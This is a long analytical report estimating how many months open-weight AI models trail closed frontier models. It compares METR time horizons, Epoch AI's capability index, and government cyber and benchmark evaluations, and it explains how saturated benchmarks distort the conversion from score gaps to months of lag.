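Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements for open and closed models. It found a lag of about 4.4 months, with the horizons of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. From that lag, it derived a task-length ratio of 1.74. The recipe reverses this calculation. The logarithm of 1.74 to base 2 is 0.80, and 5.5 × 0.80 is 4.4 months. The match therefore only confirms the arithmetic. Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction.

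The doubling time has to be the frontier's, because the lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's level. That doubling time depends on the period one fits. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it published doubling times of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the same ratio of 1.74, these give lags of 5.2, 3.4 and 2.3 months (own calculations). For a lag of a few months, a recent doubling time makes more sense than one that reaches back to 2019, but recent trends are fitted to fewer models.

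Two closed models with known release dates offer a rough test. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 3.6 months later. On METR's original tasks, their horizons were 138 and 289 minutes. Using METR's 165-day doubling time on those tasks for models since 2023, the recipe puts GPT-5 behind by 5.8 months. On the new tasks, the horizons were 214 and 320 minutes, and the matching doubling time of 131 days gives a lag of 2.5 months (own calculations). The first estimate is about two months too long, and the second is about a month too short.

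The horizons are uncertain enough to explain this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that range is 1.2 doublings above the central estimate, or about five months of progress at the 131-day doubling rate (own calculation). Analysis choices matter too. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Lowering only the frontier model's horizon by 20% would shorten a lag by 1.4 months (own calculation).

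The recipe also needs both horizons to fall within the range the tasks can measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the January set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new round of METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new round adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

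### How the lag moves from day to day

A look-back lag grows daily until a better trailing model moves its starting date forward, so on a chart it looks like the teeth of a saw. This was the course of the lag for the best open-weight model in 2026, using the September scores (own calculations):

| Date | Event | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.7 |
| 6 April | No better open model yet | 8.0 |
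| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 4.6 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 5.0 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 (152.0) | 6.9 |
| 26 July | Day before Kimi K3's weights | 8.2 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 4.7 |
| 1 September | No better open model yet | 5.9 |

Not every open model release shortens the lag. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 were each the best open model yet, but neither reached Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1, so the lag kept growing. Frontier releases don't affect the lag, because a new leader doesn't change the date on which an older one reached a given level. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, the score gap widened by 3.2 points, but the look-back lag did not change.

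People usually calculate a lag when the trailing developer releases a new model, which is when the lag is shortest. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3 each brought it down to between 4.6 and 5.7 months. The average lag over every day from 27 January to 26 July was 6.6 months (own calculation).

A group of developers also has an advantage over a single one. The lag of "open-weight models" falls whenever any member of the group makes a big enough advance, as Moonshot and Zhipu AI took turns doing in 2026, while a single developer has to wait for its own next model. Lags can differ widely between open-weight developers on the same day. Raschka's count for 3 December gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. A single developer as good as the group's typical member would therefore, on average, be further behind than the group is.

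### Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026

An average over many days avoids the problem of picking a flattering one. In the most careful published version, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, went through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day they took these steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those released by that day.
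2. Go back through the history of the frontier to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open model.
3. Count the days since then.

They then averaged the results over the whole period.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined in step 2. Edwards and Emberson used the bootstrap samples behind the ECI's margins of error. Each sample has a score for every model, so they compared the open model with a past leader within each sample and counted how often the open model scored higher. If it did so in at least 5% of samples, they considered it to have "plausibly caught up".

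Comparing scores within each sample matters because a redraw often moves both scores together. Suppose an open model scores 150, 152, 154 and 156 in four samples, while a closed model scores 151, 153, 155 and 157. The closed model is one point ahead in every sample, so the open model never wins. But if we compared every open score with every closed score, the open model would win 6 of the 16 comparisons and would appear to have caught up.

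The average lag was four months. Edwards and Emberson also report a stricter version, in which the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. By that measure, the average lag was six months.

The 5% rule favours the trailing side because it counts an open model as level with a leader that beat it in 95% of samples. At 14.2 points a year, the two months between the strict answer (six months) and the lenient one (four months) equal about 2.4 ECI points (own calculation). That is roughly how far below a past leader an open model could be and still count as having caught it. Poorer data also tends to produce a shorter lag, because the less precisely the benchmarks measure a model, the more often it wins by chance. Four months is a reasonable estimate if the question is how recent a leader the open models could plausibly have equalled, but six months is closer to what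 most people mean by "behind".

Edwards and Emberson found an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. This estimate needs no significance test and can be checked against the scores published with it, which give an average of 8.1 points over the 148 days (own calculation). The gap was smallest just after Kimi K2.5 came out, at 6.0 points, and largest in March, at 9.5, after GPT-5.4 Pro had raised the frontier and before GLM-5.1 came out.

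The two headline figures, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, are inconsistent if the lag is calculated by dividing the score gap by the frontier's yearly gain. At Epoch AI's trend of 14.2 points a year, an 8-point gap equals 6.8 months. For it to equal four months, the frontier would have to rise by 24 points a year (own calculations). Most of the mismatch comes from the 5% rule, which shortens the lag but does not change the score gap. Anyone combining a lag from one estimate with a score gap from another should first check that both used the same definition of catching up.

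### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026. The first open-weight model to reach its level was Kimi K3, whose weights came out 5.7 months later, in July. On a chart of lags over time, this lag goes at July if the chart looks backward from the open-weight release, and at February if it looks forward from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex.

Trends can be used to estimate in advance how long a trailing developer will take to reach the frontier's current level. The estimate uses the trailing developer's growth rate instead of the frontier's, because the developer has to cover the gap at its own speed. In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. Open models are 0.80 doublings behind, which is 4.4 months at the closed models' rate but would take open models only 3.1 months to make up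 (own calculation). The two figures are equal only if both groups advance at the same pace.

In practice, people tend to take today's backward-looking lag and assume that it will hold. The September scores show how well that would have worked for each new leader from April 2025 to March 2026. The middle column gives the look-back lag of the best open-weight model on the day the leader came out, and the last column gives the time until an open-weight model matched that leader (own calculations, treating Alibaba's Max models as closed and dating Kimi K3 from its weights):

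| New leader | Lag on that day (months) | Time until matched (months) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 6.9 | Not matched by 1 September (5.9 so far) |

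A forecast based on the lag on the day GPT-5 came out would have predicted an open equivalent before the end of November 2025, but it arrived in April 2026. The forecasts from October onwards missed by about a month at most, though the cases overlap heavily, and Kimi K3 alone determined the outcome of three of them.

The last column falls from 9.4 months to 5.7, but this overstates how much faster open models are catching up. Because the table ends in September, a leader from early 2026 has a completed time only if an open model matched it quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro is still unmatched, and its final figure can only be higher than 5.9. An average that leaves out unmatched leaders is therefore too short, and the bias is worst for the most recent months.

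## What published estimates find, and why they disagree

Published estimates of the lag in 2025 and 2026 range from about three to ten months. The dates and conversion rules already described explain some of this spread, but more of it comes from which tests people used and which developers they compared.

In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. On the ECI, it estimated an average lag of three months by October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Using ECI data up to December 2025, Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

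The seven-month and three-month averages come from the same organisation and the same index, and probably differ mostly because they cover different periods. An average that starts in 2023 includes the year when GPT-4 led and every rival's lag grew daily. Meta's Llama models also shortened the lag for open models in those years, but not for Chinese models. The LessWrong post introduced earlier supports this explanation. From July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, the post's results were nearly the same for Chinese open models as for all open models, but before that the Chinese lag was notably longer.

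In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old (own calculation). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, gives a lag of four to seven months. Also for hacking skills, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in October, and The Decoder reported 5.7 months from a Lyptus Research study that measured time horizons on 291 tasks.

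People often repeat these figures without saying what was measured. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months came from a fit to task lengths, but the Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* doesn't mention task lengths.

| Source | Date | Scale | Trailing side | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Benchmarks, before the ECI | Open-weight models | About 12 |
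| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI | Open-weight models | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | ECI | Chinese models | 7 on average since 2023 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| LessWrong post | May 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Open-weight models | 8–10 |
| LessWrong post | May 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Open-weight models | 4–6 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI | Open-weight models | 4 on average |
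| CAISI | July 2026 | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Time horizon, hacking tasks | Open-weight models | 5.7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Time horizon | Open-weight models | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 (93 days) |
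| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 5.8 (177 days) |

On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, is almost three months further back than the best Chinese one.

### GLM-5.2 on six sets of tests

Most rows of the table differ in several ways at once. GLM-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison, because several groups tested it. Counting every lag from its release on 16 June 2026 removes differences of date and model (own calculations, except the first row):

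| Tests | Closed model at the same level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb used it | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

CAISI and AISI tested hacking with different tasks and arrived at the same closed model, which is good evidence for that figure. The three general indices agree much less, although all are meant to measure overall ability.

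No index gives consistently longer lags than the others. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days (3.1 months) behind when its weights came out, compared with 4.7 months on the ECI. But Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days (2.3 months) behind on Raschka's index and only 1.1 months behind on the ECI. Lags on one index therefore can't be converted to lags on the other by subtracting a fixed number of months.

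Zhipu AI, which developed GLM-5.2, rated it more favorably, placing its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

### Public and private tests

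PortBench is a private benchmark, whose owner does not publish the questions. A public benchmark's questions are online, so they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also practise on them deliberately. The LessWrong post, from May 2026, was an attempt to measure how much the lag differs between public and private benchmarks.

The writers divided each benchmark into score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each level, they measured the gap between the dates when the first closed model and the first open model passed it. If the same two models set the gap at several levels of one benchmark, the writers counted only one of those gaps. Few benchmarks have results for every major model, so they had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each gap, whether some untested model would probably have reached the level first. They overruled it in several cases, always to include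 a gap. This left about 110 gaps on 17 benchmarks. The writers dated each one to the open model's release and drew smoothed curves through them.

Open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and both have grown since. The two groups have no benchmark in common, so the similar pattern is some evidence that the growth is real.

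The post suggests that open developers filter benchmark questions out of their training data less thoroughly, tune their models to the tests, or both. It suggests that private tests may also overstate open models' abilities, but by less. Tasks with checkable answers are easy to turn into benchmarks and to train on, so any developer who trains on them gets better at tests in general. Closed laboratories get more feedback from business customers, so they see more of the work that doesn't resemble a test, and the lag on real work may be longer than eight to ten months. The post labels this as speculation.

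Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, had a similar suspicion about Kimi K3. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Kimi K3's developer, found the model brittle in a way that suggested it had been tuned to popular benchmarks and performed somewhat worse elsewhere as a result.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful check on the post, because one organisation ran all the models and chose its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own published scores put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The individual scores show where the six months went:

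| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 32% |
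| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | No result |

DeepSeek V4 Pro averages slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on the first six tests but is 14 to 17 points behind on the last three (own calculations). CAISI describes two of the tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, as held out, though the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle set is only "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen it.

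The drop from the public software test to the private one is weaker evidence that open developers train to the public tests than it first appears, because the closed model in the last column shows the same drop. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, scores 73% and 41% on the two tests, almost the same as DeepSeek's 74% and 44%. Either OpenAI also tuned its small model to public tests, or PortBench requires something that the strongest models have and weaker ones lack, whoever made them. DeepSeek's poor score on CTF-Archive-Diamond fits the second explanation, because that benchmark is public.

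The LessWrong comparison has the same problem, because its private benchmarks differ from its public ones in subject as well as secrecy. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so the long lag on reasoning and the long lag on private tests may be the same finding. Several of the public benchmarks are old enough that leading models score near the maximum, which also distorts the measured lag.

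### Reasons to think the private-test lag is too long

Some of the eight to ten months may come from how people run the tests. The owner of a private benchmark has to send its questions to whichever company is running the model. To keep the questions from an open model's developer, testers often use an outside host that promises to store nothing, but bugs in the host's setup can lower the model's scores without an obvious error. Because these bugs affect closed models less, they would lengthen the measured lag, particularly on private tests.

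To avoid bad hosting, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, and it confirmed that the setup worked by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It still found a lag of eight months, so bad hosting is very unlikely to be the main cause of the long lags on private tests.

Developers of closed models have also had more access to some private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and closed models have been tested on ARC through their owners' services, which exposes the puzzles to those companies. If this raised the closed models' scores, they reached each level earlier than they otherwise would have, and the estimated lags are too long.

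Luck adds a further bias. Every score contains some random error, so the first model to pass a level is often one that scored above its true ability. For example, a model with a true ability of 48% and a measured score that typically varies by 3 points has about a 25% chance of passing a 50% level. If testers run four such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 69% (own calculation). Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, so more closed models pass early by luck. Open models can also pass early by luck, which shortens the measured lag and offsets part of the effect, but the post's writers expect the net result to favour closed models. They did not estimate its size.

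The post's figures also differ from a look-back lag in what they measure. When a new open model jumps several levels at once, the post records a gap for each level, including ones that closed models passed long before. A look-back lag counts only the highest level. On the ECI, the look-back lag was 8.2 months on the day before Kimi K3's weights came out and 4.7 months on the day itself. A fine enough set of levels would give a spread of gaps between those two numbers. Raschka's release-day figures correspond to the bottom of such a spread, so they would be shorter than the post's even on identical tests. In a discussion under the post, one of its writers explained Kimi K2.5's ten-month gap on ARC-AGI-2 by saying that the model was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap that was ten months old.

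These points suggest that eight to ten months somewhat overstates the age of the best open model's performance. The overstatement is unlikely to be large, because CAISI got eight months by a method that bad hosting and lucky first crossings could not have affected much.

CAISI's own figure also depends on its mix of tests. CAISI fits ability and difficulty much as Epoch AI does, but it fits difficulty for individual questions and uses the same slope for all of them. In May it weighted five fields equally, including abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did badly. Its July results for GLM-5.2 cover only the other four fields. Part of the drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six may therefore come from leaving out abstract reasoning rather than from a better model.

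### Hacking skills

AISI's range of four to seven months combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were then four months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind is a full attack on a simulated company network. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leader in hacking even when new. Clark takes the longer lag on long attacks as a sign that open models generalise less well. AISI is more careful, because it has few simulated networks and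 can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

How much computing testers allow can matter more than any of this. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder reported, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals ten months of progress (own calculation), nearly twice the study's estimate of the lag for open models. A tester who gave open models a smaller budget could therefore measure a long lag where none exists. AISI gave every model the same budget on the short tasks, then raised it twentyfold on a larger set of tasks and found that each open model still matched the same closed model as before.

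Kimi K3's lag appears to depend heavily on the task. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages), which would mean it had no lag on that task. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The two institutes did not convert these results into months.

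American models had improved sharply at hacking three months earlier, in April 2026. AISI counts the gains made by that month's Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. It warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag doesn't predict whether open models will make similar gains.

### Models that the public cannot use

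Mythos Preview raises a separate problem, because Anthropic never made it generally available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company gave it only to trusted defenders, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Without such models, the public frontier understates what the leading laboratories can do, by an amount that varies widely across benchmarks. In CAISI's results for exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, the best public model scored 40.7 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles GLM-5.2's gap to the frontier, from 19.3 points to 35.8. It adds only two points to the gap on PortBench and nothing on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GPT-5.5 did better (own calculations). Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index,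 put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

A withheld model affects the lag only when an open model reaches a level that the withheld model reached first. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, and anyone could use Opus 4.6 two months before Mythos Preview was publicly known, so counting Mythos Preview doesn't change GLM-5.2's lag. But if a laboratory has a private model at 120 points in April, the first public model at 120 comes out in August, and an open model reaches 120 in October, the open model is two months behind the public frontier and six months behind the private one.

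Even models that do go on sale exist for some time beforehand. The lag between two developers, as opposed to their products, is

developer lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − trailing developer's delay before release

Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 at release. If Anthropic had held Claude back for 60 days before release and Moonshot had held Kimi back for 30, the lag between the companies would be 94 days. These delays are hypothetical, since neither company publishes the real ones. Delays before release add to the true lag only by the amount that the leader's delay exceeds the follower's.

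CAISI's tests measure something between the public and the private frontier. CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, which may be less useful to them in fields such as hacking.

By September, Fasano and colleagues considered the head start over. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could also build complete attacks on its own. This doesn't contradict Barry's lag of six to seven months, because a model can gain the same ability as an earlier one before it matches that model's score.

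### A forecast for 3 December 2026

The estimates disagree even about whether the lag is growing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models from January to September 2025, and a shorter one in 2026. The LessWrong post found that lags had grown since January 2025, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) bases its forecast on a single trend, the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, a company that sells AI services, found that the lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. Extending the trend in a straight line gave a lag of zero around 3 December 2026, six months after the post.

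Dborin did not believe this result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate Artificial Analysis measures. The average lag was just under five months, and the trend was almost completely flat. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro as of that same day. Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin the Intelligence Index, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast. But the lag can be zero only if an open model at least matches the leader, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's deficit of 31 points on an index from the same company makes that very unlikely. The 14 points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo alone corresponded to a lag of almost three months.

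The flat average did not do especially well either, and whether it looks better than the line depends on the date. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the lag was 2.1 months, which is closer to the line's zero than to the average's five. On 3 December, the measured lag was 3.1 months, which is closer to five.

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index in mid-June. For the line to be right, open models would have had to draw level by 3 December, making nine months' worth of frontier progress in 5.6 months. That is 1.6 times the pace of the closed laboratories (own calculation). A straight line doesn't show whether developers can sustain that pace, and extending it into 2027 would put open models steadily further ahead.

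Extrapolating from two of Raschka's figures repeats the mistake, because the result depends heavily on which two are chosen. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, and a line through those two points reaches zero at the end of May 2027. A line to the same November point from Llama 3.1-405B, which was 71 days behind in July 2024, reaches zero in 2047 (own calculations).

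## How saturated benchmarks distort the conversion

In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, both it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% or more on four of the nine tests. Scores that high are poor evidence about a lag, because near the maximum a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score. A small scoring error can therefore change the estimated lag by several months.

### From a scoring error to an error in months

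The logistic curve behind the ECI is steepest at a score of 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%. At a score of *p*, one more point of capability raises the expected score by *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the benchmark's slope. An error of *e* in the score therefore becomes

error in capability = *e* / (*a* × *p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that the slope is 0.1, which lies between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, that the frontier gains 14 points a year, and that a score is wrong by two percentage points (own calculations):

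| Score | Error in capability (points) | Error in lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The same error shifts the estimate by 3.6 months at a score of 5%, because the curve is symmetric. Even rounding matters near the top, since a published score of 97% could be anything from 96.5% to 97.5%, a range that covers 3.0 months of frontier progress (own calculation).

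Doubling the slope to 0.2 halves every figure in the table, but it also halves the time the frontier takes to go from 5% to 95%, from about four years to two (own calculation).

The table assumes a fixed error of two points, but the error from luck in the choice of questions shrinks near 0% and 100%. On a 100-question test, this luck typically moves a score by 5 points at 50% and by 2.2 points at 95%. The resulting error in the lag roughly doubles, from 1.7 months to 3.9, whereas a fixed error in the score would make it grow fivefold (own calculations). Mistakes in the answer key don't shrink like this. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 97%, and so might a much weaker one that happens to share some of the mistakes. Such mistakes can be common even in carefully written tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update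 that dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

### Ceilings and floors

In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had an ECI score of 119.8, almost six points below GPT-4's 125.7. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the two models were only one percentage point apart, at 91% and 92%. Judged by that test alone, the open model would have seemed to have caught up.

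A test that is too hard hides differences in the same way. In the same data, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both scored 0% on FrontierMath, which suggests no gap. They scored 4% and 32% on the easier mock AIME, and their ECI scores were 6.8 points apart.

This compression distorts a look-back lag only when scores are noisy, because the curve itself never changes the order of two models. Suppose a model is ten points, or 8.6 months, behind the leader, and the test has a slope of 0.1. If the two are on either side of the midpoint, they score 38% and 62%. Near the top, they might score 95.3% and 98.2%. With a typical random error of two percentage points in each score, the weaker model would come out ahead about 15% of the time near the top and practically never in the middle (own calculations). Rules that ignore small differences, such as the one behind Epoch AI's October 2025 lag estimate,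 make this problem worse.

Compression can also make a constant lag look like a trend. Suppose a trailing developer is always exactly six months, or seven points, behind. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the two developers' raw scores differ by about 2 percentage points when the leader is near 5%. The difference grows to about 17 points when they are on either side of 50%, then shrinks to about 2 points when the leader reaches 98% (own calculations). A chart of raw scores would show the trailing developer falling behind and then catching up.

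OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for that model, lists GPQA Diamond scores for six models, all near the ceiling, between 92.6% and 96.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest, although it had the highest ECI score of any model at the start of that month, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 95.3%. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 scored 44.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%. The two tests measure different skills, so the Terminal-Bench scores don't prove that the GPQA Diamond ranking is wrong, but a test on which six models score within four points of each other is little use for measuring a lag.

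### How fast benchmarks saturate

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but some have since saturated faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, solved 13% of this set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's page gives 87.8% for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from September. The benchmark's June update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, which may have raised later scores, but 19 problems are too few to account for most of the rise.

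Tier 4 now has 43 problems, 41 of them private. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems, so a later model can beat it by at most one. The scores and ECI values of GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 imply a slope of about 0.32. At that slope, one extra problem corresponds to about eight days of frontier progress in the middle of the range, and to almost two months between 39 and 40 solved (own calculations, ignoring the corrections).

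The abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 stayed in its useful range for even less time. Claude Opus 5, released in late July 2026, scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% less than two months later. OpenAI ran its model with two changed settings, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. With a slope of 0.1, this jump would amount to 77 ECI points, or five and a half years of progress at the usual rate (own calculation). That estimate is absurd, and the conversion can fail this badly when a single release takes a benchmark from mostly unsolved to solved.

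METR's time horizons have an upper limit too. METR expanded its task suite in January 2026 because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The larger suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated.

Rebuilding a benchmark from new material can keep it useful for longer. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it made another version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, the two models scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The new version leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but testers would have to run older models on it before they could use it to measure how many months a model trails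 the frontier.

### What a stitched index fixes

A fitted index such as the ECI reduces these problems by giving saturated tests less influence, so its estimates depend more on harder tests as easier ones saturate. Under the original least-squares fit, a score of 95% had about 1/28 as much influence on a model's estimated capability as a score of 50% on an equally steep benchmark. In the Bayesian version, which assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, the ratio is about 1/5 (own calculations).

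This works only if enough hard tests exist. On OpenAI's page, GPT-6 Astra scores at least 95% on Tier 4, GPQA Diamond and three versions of ARC-AGI. The tests where it scores below 60% mostly involve long tasks with software tools, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%) and AutomationBench (41.4%). As mathematics tests saturate, such tests have more influence on the top of a general index. That matters because models can differ in their strengths. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that GPT-6 Astra has the highest ECI score and leads on mathematics, but not on software engineering.

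The top of the scale also has wider margins of error. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, equal to 5.5 months of frontier progress, while o3's is 3.2 points wide (own calculations). Part of the difference arises because the scale fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and o3 is much closer to that score. A comparison between two models can be somewhat more certain than their separate intervals suggest. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) makes this point about time horizons, explaining that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

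The assumed curve is harder to check. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was 12 hours. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's results, yet its estimated horizon fell to nine hours.

This happened because strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, while a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them makes the whole curve shallower and moves its 50% crossing point to longer tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. METR also tried eleven alternative methods and found that the reasonable ones gave horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 for this model. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is 2.5 months of progress (own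 calculation).

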